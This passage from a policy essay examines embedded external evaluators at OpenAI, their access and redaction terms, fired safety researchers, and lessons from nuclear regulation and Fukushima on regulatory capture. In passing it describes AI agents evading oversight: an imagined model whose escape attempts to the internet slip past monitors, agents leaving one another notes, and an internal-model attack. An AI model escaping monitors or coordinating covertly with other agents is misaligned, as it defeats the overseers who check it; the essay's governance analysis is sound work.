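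Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer says that nobody read the monitors' alerts one weekend. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the alert records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents.

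### How close this comes to an employee's access

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

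Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also cited a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote and Transluce's statement support the article's main point.

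Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors without being required to. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. The company may be using the pilots to work up to fuller access, or lowering the standard it expects people to judge it by. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The terms of that assessment should show which explanation is right.

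Evaluators had already proposed a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared six days after the pledges. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. The company does not own them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
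3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board directly. The company has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect certain interests such as security and privacy.
4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

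OpenAI meets part of the second condition, since it chose four organisations with different specialities. Transluce's terms also meet parts of the first and third. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but does not otherwise pay it. Transluce can also go directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the full report.

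The agreements fall short mainly on access and publication. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Most of the agents' activity in the July attack came from a model of this kind. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

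The letter's signatories include Transluce's chief executive and a METR employee, whose organisations would benefit from wider access. But many other signatories are academics with no obvious stake in the contracts, and the conditions resemble those that already apply to inspectors and auditors in other industries.

### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle in advance. The table compares their recommendations with Transluce's pilot.

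| Question | Charnock and colleagues recommend | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and alignment | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff and records, with the access of employees doing similar work | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
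| How long | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Once, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
| On what terms | Access by default, and a reason for each refusal | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| What to publish | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | One report, with wider redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
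| Where to take concerns | A named senior employee, then the board | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board committee |

Evaluators need several kinds of information so they can check each against the others. For example, a company's records might list every agent as monitored, but an engineer might mention that one team has an exemption. Evaluators could then test the live system to see whether an agent can exploit that exemption.

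Duration involves a harder trade-off. A fixed period is easy to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time. The Hugging Face investigation was planned for two days on site but took six. An open-ended assessment avoids this, but the two sides may disagree about when it is finished. In either case, the company may change its models and safeguards after the evaluators leave. Continuous assessment lets evaluators examine those changes and check that repairs last. But it occupies more experts and keeps them close to the people they are judging, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues periodically review the findings.

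If evaluators can't work inside a company continuously, someone has to choose the dates of their assessments. A company that chooses the dates may pick times when it expects good results, and one that knows a date in advance can prepare for the assessment. Assessments triggered by events, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, depend on the company reporting those events. Surprise visits show how people normally work, but the company may have trouble arranging security clearance and supervision at short notice. Charnock and colleagues suggest combining regular assessments with extra ones after important events until continuous work is possible.

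There may not be enough evaluators to place inside AI companies. Few organisations are qualified, and people working inside one company are not available to test other companies' models. The work can also be expensive. METR and Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts used about $400,000 worth of computing from AI services.

Developers worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. Company-owned devices, supervised rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival would reduce that risk. In the summer pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood accepted escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. With strict enough rules, evaluators might pose less risk to secrets than employees, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

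Legal risk is harder to reduce. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. California sued OpenAI in the same month that the company signed its agreements, so OpenAI has good reason to care what outsiders write down. Charnock and colleagues want clear procedures for handling court orders but conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risk. That seems right, because an assessment that could never produce embarrassing evidence would not reassure anyone.

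The rules on publication improved during 2026. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its public post on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). For the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary, which OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo and Transluce will be able to explain whether redactions affected their conclusions. But OpenAI granted these improvements by contract and could offer worse terms next time.

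### Employees who talk to evaluators

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property.

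OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gives no details. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

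Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers' account depends partly on conversations they have no written record of. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between those evaluators and its own researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and it signed the four agreements about five weeks later.

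Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make the evaluators' work harder. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. Apollo's agreement adds to this problem. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so someone with a complaint about a manager must expect the company to find out.

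Workers at American nuclear plants are better protected than AI company employees, because NRC rules forbid their employers to punish them for taking a safety concern to the agency. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company, but it does not give the same protection to those who tell a private evaluator. A developer could protect these employees by stating in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to penalise anyone who keeps to those rules.

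### Evaluators and inspectors compared

Charnock and colleagues cite the NRC's resident inspectors as a precedent for keeping outside evaluators inside AI companies continuously. Both groups work on site, but they differ in who sends them and what they can do about a problem.

| | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors | ONR site inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | OpenAI chooses the organisation, and in at least some cases approves its staff | NRC | ONR |
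| Paid by | Depends on the agreement; Transluce takes no payment | NRC, largely from fees on the industry | ONR, which charges the licensee for their time |
| Access | Agreed models, records and staff | The same immediate access as plant employees, usually without an escort | Legal powers to enter the site, see documents and question people, but no full-time presence |
| Publication | The evaluator's report, after OpenAI has asked for redactions | Quarterly NRC reports | ONR's own reports |
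| Power to stop work | None | The inspector alerts the NRC, which can order a shutdown | Inspectors can prohibit a dangerous activity, and ONR can order a shutdown under LC31 |

The main difference is that a nuclear licensee cannot choose a more lenient regulator or end its relationship with ONR after a critical report, whereas OpenAI can decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator. An evaluator that wants to return may therefore feel some pressure to be agreeable, even if it accepts no money. Payment by the company is a less important difference, because the nuclear industry also pays for most of its own regulation.

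Private evaluators have some advantages. METR and Apollo specialise in testing frontier models, and few governments have comparable expertise. They could also start work within months, without waiting for a new law. Four organisations with different methods may notice more than a single regulator would, if they can compare their findings.

### Without the power to stop work

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that the monitors miss one in five attempts by Larch, the imaginary model, to reach the internet during reinforcement learning. She wants the run to pause, but the head of safety thinks the isolation is strong enough without the monitors. She takes her concern to a board committee, which agrees with the head of safety. She can still describe the problem in her next quarterly report, but the run may be over by then. A regulator with the power to impose a hold could pause the run while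 somebody outside the company considered the disagreement.

Many findings won't cause such a conflict. Anthropic quickly fixed the bug that METR found because the fix was easy and nobody wanted to keep the bug. Evaluators' lack of power matters most when acting on a finding would delay an important model and the evidence is open to argument. Publicity could then put some pressure on the company, but redactions weaken that pressure and it may come too late.

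Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They recognise that this is hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, because developers might refuse to take part. It would also help only if the government could act, and American and British officials have no general power to stop the training run of an unreleased model.

Existing laws and codes give outsiders some role in overseeing AI developers. The EU's code of practice expects developers that sign it to have qualified external evaluators test their models. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Under SB 53, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three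 months. Officials could check these summaries much more easily if they also had an unredacted report from an embedded evaluator. None of these provisions requires developers to hold a training run until an evaluator approves it.

A developer could create a limited hold by stating in its published safety framework that it will pause a run if an evaluator reports certain problems. SB 53 penalises large developers that do not follow their frameworks, so California could enforce the promise while it remained in the framework. This would resemble one of ONR's derived powers, but the developer could later delete the promise, and no regulator could impose the same hold in its place.

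American meat inspection offers a stronger model. Slaughterhouses may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so work stops if the inspector leaves. If METR left OpenAI in protest, training could continue. A law could require evaluators to be present during the riskiest training and tests, so that a developer that obstructed them or drove them out would risk having to stop that work.

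When ONR hires outside specialists, they give technical advice and ONR makes the decision. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to admit evaluators, appoint the evaluators itself and receive their unredacted findings, while its own officials decided whether to impose a hold. If private evaluators had a veto instead, an organisation that answers to its own board and donors could stop another company's work, and would need protection against lawsuits if it was wrong. Employees might also be more guarded with someone who could halt their project.

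## Fukushima and the risk that close dialogue captures the regulator

A government regulator with powers like ONR's would not need a company's invitation, so it would avoid the main weakness of private evaluators. It could still grow too close to the companies it oversees. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in 1971, when he argued that industries often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on preventing capture, use the word only when the industry intended to shape the rules in its favour and worked to do so. By their definition, a regulator that is lenient out of ignorance is incompetent but not captured.

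A regulator can be captured without bribery in at least four ways. Inspectors may have spent years in the industry, or hope to work there later. They may depend on the company for nearly everything they know about the plant. Their agency may belong to a ministry that also wants the industry to grow. And after years of reasonable compromises with people they like, they may find it hard to say no. Regular dialogue is most relevant to the last of these, though it can also make inspectors more dependent on what the company tells them.

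### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor station run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three working reactors shut down as intended. A tsunami then flooded the site and knocked out most of the backup electricity, the cooling failed, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. According to the 2015 report by the director general of the IAEA, the flood overcame several layers of protection at once because the design had not fully dealt with hazards from outside the plant.

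TEPCO had several estimates of how high a tsunami might be.

| Date | Height | Origin of the figure | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | A wave recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | Designed the plant for it |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A new method that industry and academic engineers had agreed | Raised some pump motors |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | A trial calculation from a 2002 forecast by government earthquake experts | Asked for more study |
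| 2008–09 | About 9 m | A trial calculation from traces of a tsunami in the year 869 | Told the regulator in 2009, and asked for more study |
| 11 March 2011 | 14 to 15 m | The actual flood around the reactors, which stood 10 m above sea level | |

The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), as part of the same energy agency that promoted nuclear power.

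NISA had an early chance to learn of the danger. When the government's experts published their forecast in 2002, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do at Fukushima. A TEPCO employee wrote in an email, later disclosed in court, that he had resisted for about 40 minutes. NISA let the matter drop, and TEPCO did the calculation only six years later, for its own purposes. It got a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

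In 2009, TEPCO told NISA about the nine-metre estimate. A tsunami of that height was enough to flood the seawater pumps used for cooling. TEPCO kept the larger figure to itself until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. Company officials had dismissed the study behind that figure as "unrealistic", according to *후쿠시마의 교훈* ("Lessons of Fukushima"), a report from the campaign group Greenpeace. TEPCO took no interim precautions after its estimates went up, and NISA did not require any, according to a passage from the IAEA's report in the International Business Times.

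In its July 2012 report, an investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all electricity. It also found that in the early 1990s, when a government safety commission was considering whether plants should prepare for a long power failure, officials asked the power companies to draft reasons why this was unnecessary. A later inquiry by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes the parliamentary report's view that TEPCO "had a large influence on the government regulatory agencies".

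Over 50 years, 68 former METI officials also went to work for electricity companies, by the ministry's count. One of them, a former head of the energy agency that included NISA, became an adviser to TEPCO two months before the accident.

### Knowledge that nobody wanted

*Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (Juraku and Sugawara, 2021) explains how Japanese companies could follow the rules and still ignore a danger that specialists had recognised. It borrows the term "uncomfortable knowledge" for information that threatens an institution. Here, that information would have come from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different combinations of failures could lead to an accident.

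In the 1990s, Japanese companies assessed the risk from faults inside their plants. Some of the experts advising the regulator accepted this as a first step and expected the next round of reviews, ten years later, to add hazards such as earthquakes and floods. The second round added little except earthquakes. The government made the reviews compulsory in 2002 but did not legally require them to include risk assessment, so a company could pass without calculating the risk from a flood.

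The industry had a reason to avoid that calculation, because it had told the public for years that its plants were absolutely safe, and a bad result for tsunamis would have undermined that claim. Published estimates put the chance of a serious accident at a hundredth to a thousandth of the limits under discussion. One expert, who admitted that these estimates left out external hazards, assumed without clear evidence that the margin was wide enough to cover them. After an earthquake hit another TEPCO plant in 2007, officials discussed planning for a nuclear accident caused by a natural disaster, but they left the emergency plans alone because a change "might fuel unrest and misunderstanding of local residents".

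*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies this history to AI and warns that developers could overlook risks in the same way when they use models internally, where outsiders can't see. The comparison is fair, because a developer could run every legally required test on a single copy of a model and never examine what a thousand copies do when they can leave each other messages. The paper describes the problem as one of Japanese governance before Fukushima, but Juraku and Sugawara's main finding is that it outlasted the reforms. If that finding is right, a government can't cure the problem just by making the regulator independent.

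### How much capture explains

A second official inquiry, by a cabinet-appointed committee, also reported in July 2012 and put less weight on collusion. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* gives more ordinary reasons why nobody had prepared for a large tsunami. Earthquakes were the only external hazard with an established method of risk assessment. People were busy rechecking the plants against new earthquake standards. NISA had too few staff to keep up with regulators abroad, and earthquake databases left out ancient events with sparse records. The government and the companies believed that a severe accident could not happen in Japan.

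Some of the science was poor. According to the IAEA, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes of that size had struck similar coasts elsewhere. The IAEA also found that several bodies shared responsibility for nuclear safety and that it was not fully clear which of them could give binding orders quickly.

In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate people who had fled the area. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 forecast, the resulting seawall would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was much larger than the forecast one and the wave came from a wider front. One judge dissented, arguing that TEPCO could also have made its buildings watertight.

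Weak science explains why the plant's designers chose three metres in 1966, but not why TEPCO and NISA did so little after 2008. Watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have been cheap compared with a seawall, and neither required anyone to settle whether the right figure was nine metres or 15. The cabinet's committee rejected the excuse that the disaster was unforeseeable. It concluded that people had excluded events they thought unlikely, including the tsunami.

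Capture explains the delay better, but NISA seems to have absorbed the industry's beliefs more than served its interests. A regulator that shares a company's mistaken beliefs can't protect the public or the company from them. In the usual theory, a captured regulator gives the industry what is good for it, but the accident ruined TEPCO, and the government had to take control of the company in 2012.

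Other plants on the same coast make it harder to blame NISA alone. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa station almost 15 metres above the sea, and the station shut down safely after a tsunami of about 13 metres. At Tokai, the operator had begun raising the wall around its cooling pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. NISA regulated both companies as well as TEPCO, but they protected their plants without much pressure from it. Its weakness therefore mattered most at TEPCO, which was less inclined to act.

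### Japan's reforms

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA has five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent, and it is attached to the Ministry of the Environment instead of METI. The law restricts staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power. New safety rules took effect in 2013, covering tsunamis, severe accidents and the loss of several safety systems at once, and existing plants had to meet them before they could restart. *Structural Ignorance in Nuclear Safety and Emergency Preparedness Controversies* (Juraku and Sugawara, 2019) also lists more voluntary safety work by operators and better emergency planning among the improvements that people usually credit to the reform.

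The NRA has shown that it can refuse operators. From 2021 to 2023, it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station because of security lapses. In November 2024, it rejected the restart of Tsuruga's second reactor because its operator could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first such rejection under the new rules.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) still relies on companies for information. In January 2026, Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have improperly chosen the earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant, and the NRA suspended its review. The NRA had first learned of the problem from a tip-off rather than from its own examination of the data.

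Political pressure also returned. A 2023 law moved the decision on how long reactors may run out of the NRA's legislation and into METI's. The NRA's commissioners approved their part of the change by four votes to one. The dissenter argued that the change did not improve safety.

Outsiders disagree about the quality of the new rules. Greenpeace (2015) complained that the IAEA, in its report, ignored flaws in Japan's new earthquake standards and was too confident that the earthquake itself had not damaged the reactors, since nobody had yet been able to inspect much of the equipment. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, while the IAEA leans the other way because its statute requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy as well as safety.

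### Telling good dialogue from bad

NISA knew too little about TEPCO's calculations for most of the three years before the Fukushima accident, so the accident does not show that regulators should talk to companies less. NISA kept inspectors at the plant, but the estimates circulated among engineers and executives at TEPCO's head office. An inspector with good access to them might have seen the 15.7-metre figure in 2008.

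In 2009, NISA heard an estimate that exceeded the plant's design, but no rule required it to do anything in response. Suppose the law had given TEPCO 30 days to add temporary protection or explain in writing why the estimate was wrong, and had made both the estimate and the explanation public. TEPCO could still have argued that it needed further study, but it would have had to tell people living near the plant, and NISA would have had to accept or reject the argument under its own name.

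The 2002 request failed for a different reason. The company decided whether the regulator's question deserved an answer. Under LC15, ONR can demand a safety review and choose its subject, so an inspector in the same position would not have to persuade the company. She might still drop the request, but she could not blame the company's refusal for that.

A regulator should also do its own thinking. Inspectors can properly ask a company for facts, calculations and its opinion of a proposed rule. But when officials asked the power companies to write the case against preparing for a long power failure, they handed over reasoning they should have done themselves. ONR's warnings about giving feedback on drafts guard against the reverse mistake, in which the regulator starts doing the licensee's job.

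### British safeguards and how well they work

Britain has not removed every route to capture. Few organisations employ nuclear engineers, so ONR inevitably recruits people who have worked for licensees or their contractors, and it relies on other protections against capture.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers cannot direct ONR's individual decisions | A government that wants a plant approved | Hard to test, since ministers can apply pressure without leaving a record |
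| ONR publishes its project assessment reports | Private bargains and weak reasoning | The Hinkley Point C reports describe shortfalls, but say little about rejected drafts |
| Inspectors outside the project check contentious decisions | Loyalty to a familiar company | ONR requires written, separate answers, though all from its own staff |
| ONR can prosecute licensees | Habits of agreement | It prosecuted Sellafield, which a court fined £332,500 in 2024 |
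| Foreign regulators review the system | Blind spots that ONR and the industry share | An IAEA team came in 2019 |

The first safeguard matters because British departments have sided with the industry before. The Guardian revealed in June 2011 that, two days after the Fukushima earthquake, officials in the business department were emailing nuclear companies about how to protect the industry's reputation, and that the energy department joined in. At the time, the nuclear inspectorate was part of HSE and answered to neither department. DESNZ, the energy department's successor, now sponsors ONR, which puts ONR somewhat closer to the position Japan's regulator was in before reformers moved it.

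The Sellafield prosecution is better evidence of ONR's independence than its formal structure is, because ONR deals with the company constantly and must go on doing so. Sellafield pleaded guilty to cyber security failures that lasted from 2019 to 2023. The case shows that ONR will act against a licensee it knows well, but four years is a long time for such failures to continue under close supervision.

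Foreign reviews deserve less trust, because a similar IAEA team that visited Japan in 2007 found that NISA was effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law make this clearer.

British companies' complaints that ONR is too cautious are also weak evidence against capture, because a regulator can be strict about small things and deferential about large ones. TEPCO could truthfully have called its regulator demanding, yet according to the IAEA, Japan's inspection programme was so rigid that it made it harder for inspectors to spot new problems.

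### AI companies and the people who oversee them

All four routes to capture already exist in AI, although the evidence for them is uneven.

**Shared careers.** Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Governments have hired from the companies to make up for this. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AISI, and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of safety at its American counterpart in 2024.

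People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak set up the British institute as prime minister and later became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that vets such appointments barred him from lobbying the government for two years after he left office. These moves mean that an official assessing a developer may well be assessing a future employer, which is what Japan's staffing rule tries to prevent. They don't show that anybody made a bad decision in return for a job.

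Shared careers can also help outside overseers, because someone who has worked for one may be more willing to talk to another. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had worked at AISI before he became the company's main contact for METR.

Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, by Hatheway's figures, so officials and academics often need a company's help even to repeat its tests. Secrecy can also hide that help. Epoch AI, a research institute, used money from OpenAI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Its contract barred it from disclosing the funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch AI apologised for not being more open. There is no evidence that the money changed the results, but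 readers of the announcement should have been able to take the funding into account.

The way testing is funded may also create a risk of capture. According to Hatheway, METR accepts free computing from developers whose models it examines, and a developer could stop providing it to an evaluator it dislikes. Nuclear licensees cannot withhold ONR's fees in the same way.

**Promotion and safety in one department.** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job is to help American business. In February 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. Both bodies do serious testing, but their position in government is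 closer to NISA's than to the NRA's.

AI safety is a small field. In July 2025, researchers from AISI, METR, Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a paper urging developers to keep models' reasoning readable. The advice was good, and the field would be worse off if these researchers avoided each other. But a regulator that later had to judge whether OpenAI had followed the advice might have trouble finding an expert who was not a co-author or a friend of one.

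The White House plan that Hatheway criticised in May 2026 went further, because a working group of executives and officials would have designed the government's procedure for vetting models made by the executives' own companies. Officials would need technical advice from the companies on such a procedure, but they do not need the companies to take part in deciding what counts as passing.

Companies also try to influence the law before there is a regulator to capture. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Time magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and that the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act included some of the changes OpenAI wanted. In 2025, OpenAI's president and other backers launched a political fund of more than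 $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

For now, companies' influence probably matters most in deciding what powers a future regulator will have. Few governments can yet stop a model, so companies gain more by limiting those powers than by befriending inspectors. Even a scrupulously independent regulator could then be unable to do much.

An AI regulator would have one advantage over Japan's nuclear regulator: if it doubted one developer's claim about what was technically possible, it could ask a rival. Japan's electricity companies were regional monopolies that spoke through one federation, while AI developers compete fiercely and disagree about regulation. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for stronger rules. Asking a rival would help less with a belief that every developer shared, such as that a certain kind of test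 was reliable.

### The regulator that keeps its distance

Japan has also tried the opposite of close dialogue. Juraku and Sugawara report that the NRA reacted to the charge of capture by becoming reluctant to talk to any outsiders. Its principles commit it to decisions "based solely on the latest scientific and technological information". When it adopted safety goals, an official told a public inquiry that the goals had nothing to do with what society would accept, even though science alone cannot determine how much risk people should bear.

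This affected technical decisions as well. The NRA requires companies to assess their plants' risks but largely keeps the results separate from its own rules, while METI oversees the companies' voluntary safety work. Some power stations have copied this division by putting compliance and voluntary improvement in different departments, so a discovery by one group may never lead the other to question a basic assumption. Juraku and Sugawara suspect that the NRA also avoids relaxing any requirement, even where the risk figures support doing so, because critics would call it capture.

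In 2016, the NRA stopped the use of computer forecasts of radioactive fallout in emergency decisions. The forecasts had failed to guide the evacuation in 2011, partly because the accident had cut off the data they needed. There were good arguments against relying on them, but the NRA did not explain in detail why it thought they had no use at all, or hold a public discussion. Local governments that asked whether they could still use the forecasts got conflicting answers from different parts of the government.

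A nuclear regulator can tolerate some isolation because reactors change slowly, but an AI regulator that kept this kind of distance would quickly fall behind. It would see the documents developers chose to submit, months after the people who wrote them had moved on to another model. It might demand tests that no longer measured anything useful, and it would be unlikely to hear that developers' staff had noticed AI agents leaving each other notes.

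The NRA's rules on meetings suggest a compromise. In early 2013, the NRA removed a senior official who had met Tsuruga's owner alone and handed over a draft report on the fault beneath the plant. It has since required at least two officials to attend meetings with companies, and it publishes a summary of each meeting. An AI regulator could do the same without talking to developers less often. The published summaries would have to leave out security details and some trade secrets, so a second official, from a team that does not deal with that developer, could keep the full version.

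Limits on staff moves would be harder to get right. If a regulator barred its experts from joining any developer for two years, few people would leave a well-paid laboratory job to work for it, and those who stayed away from industry for long would lose touch with the technology. The regulator could instead keep new recruits off their former employer's cases and bar its experts for two years only from joining developers whose hold points they had helped to decide. With so few leading developers, even that narrower rule could soon rule out most of the jobs an inspector might want next, so the regulator would have to pay enough to persuade inspectors to stay.
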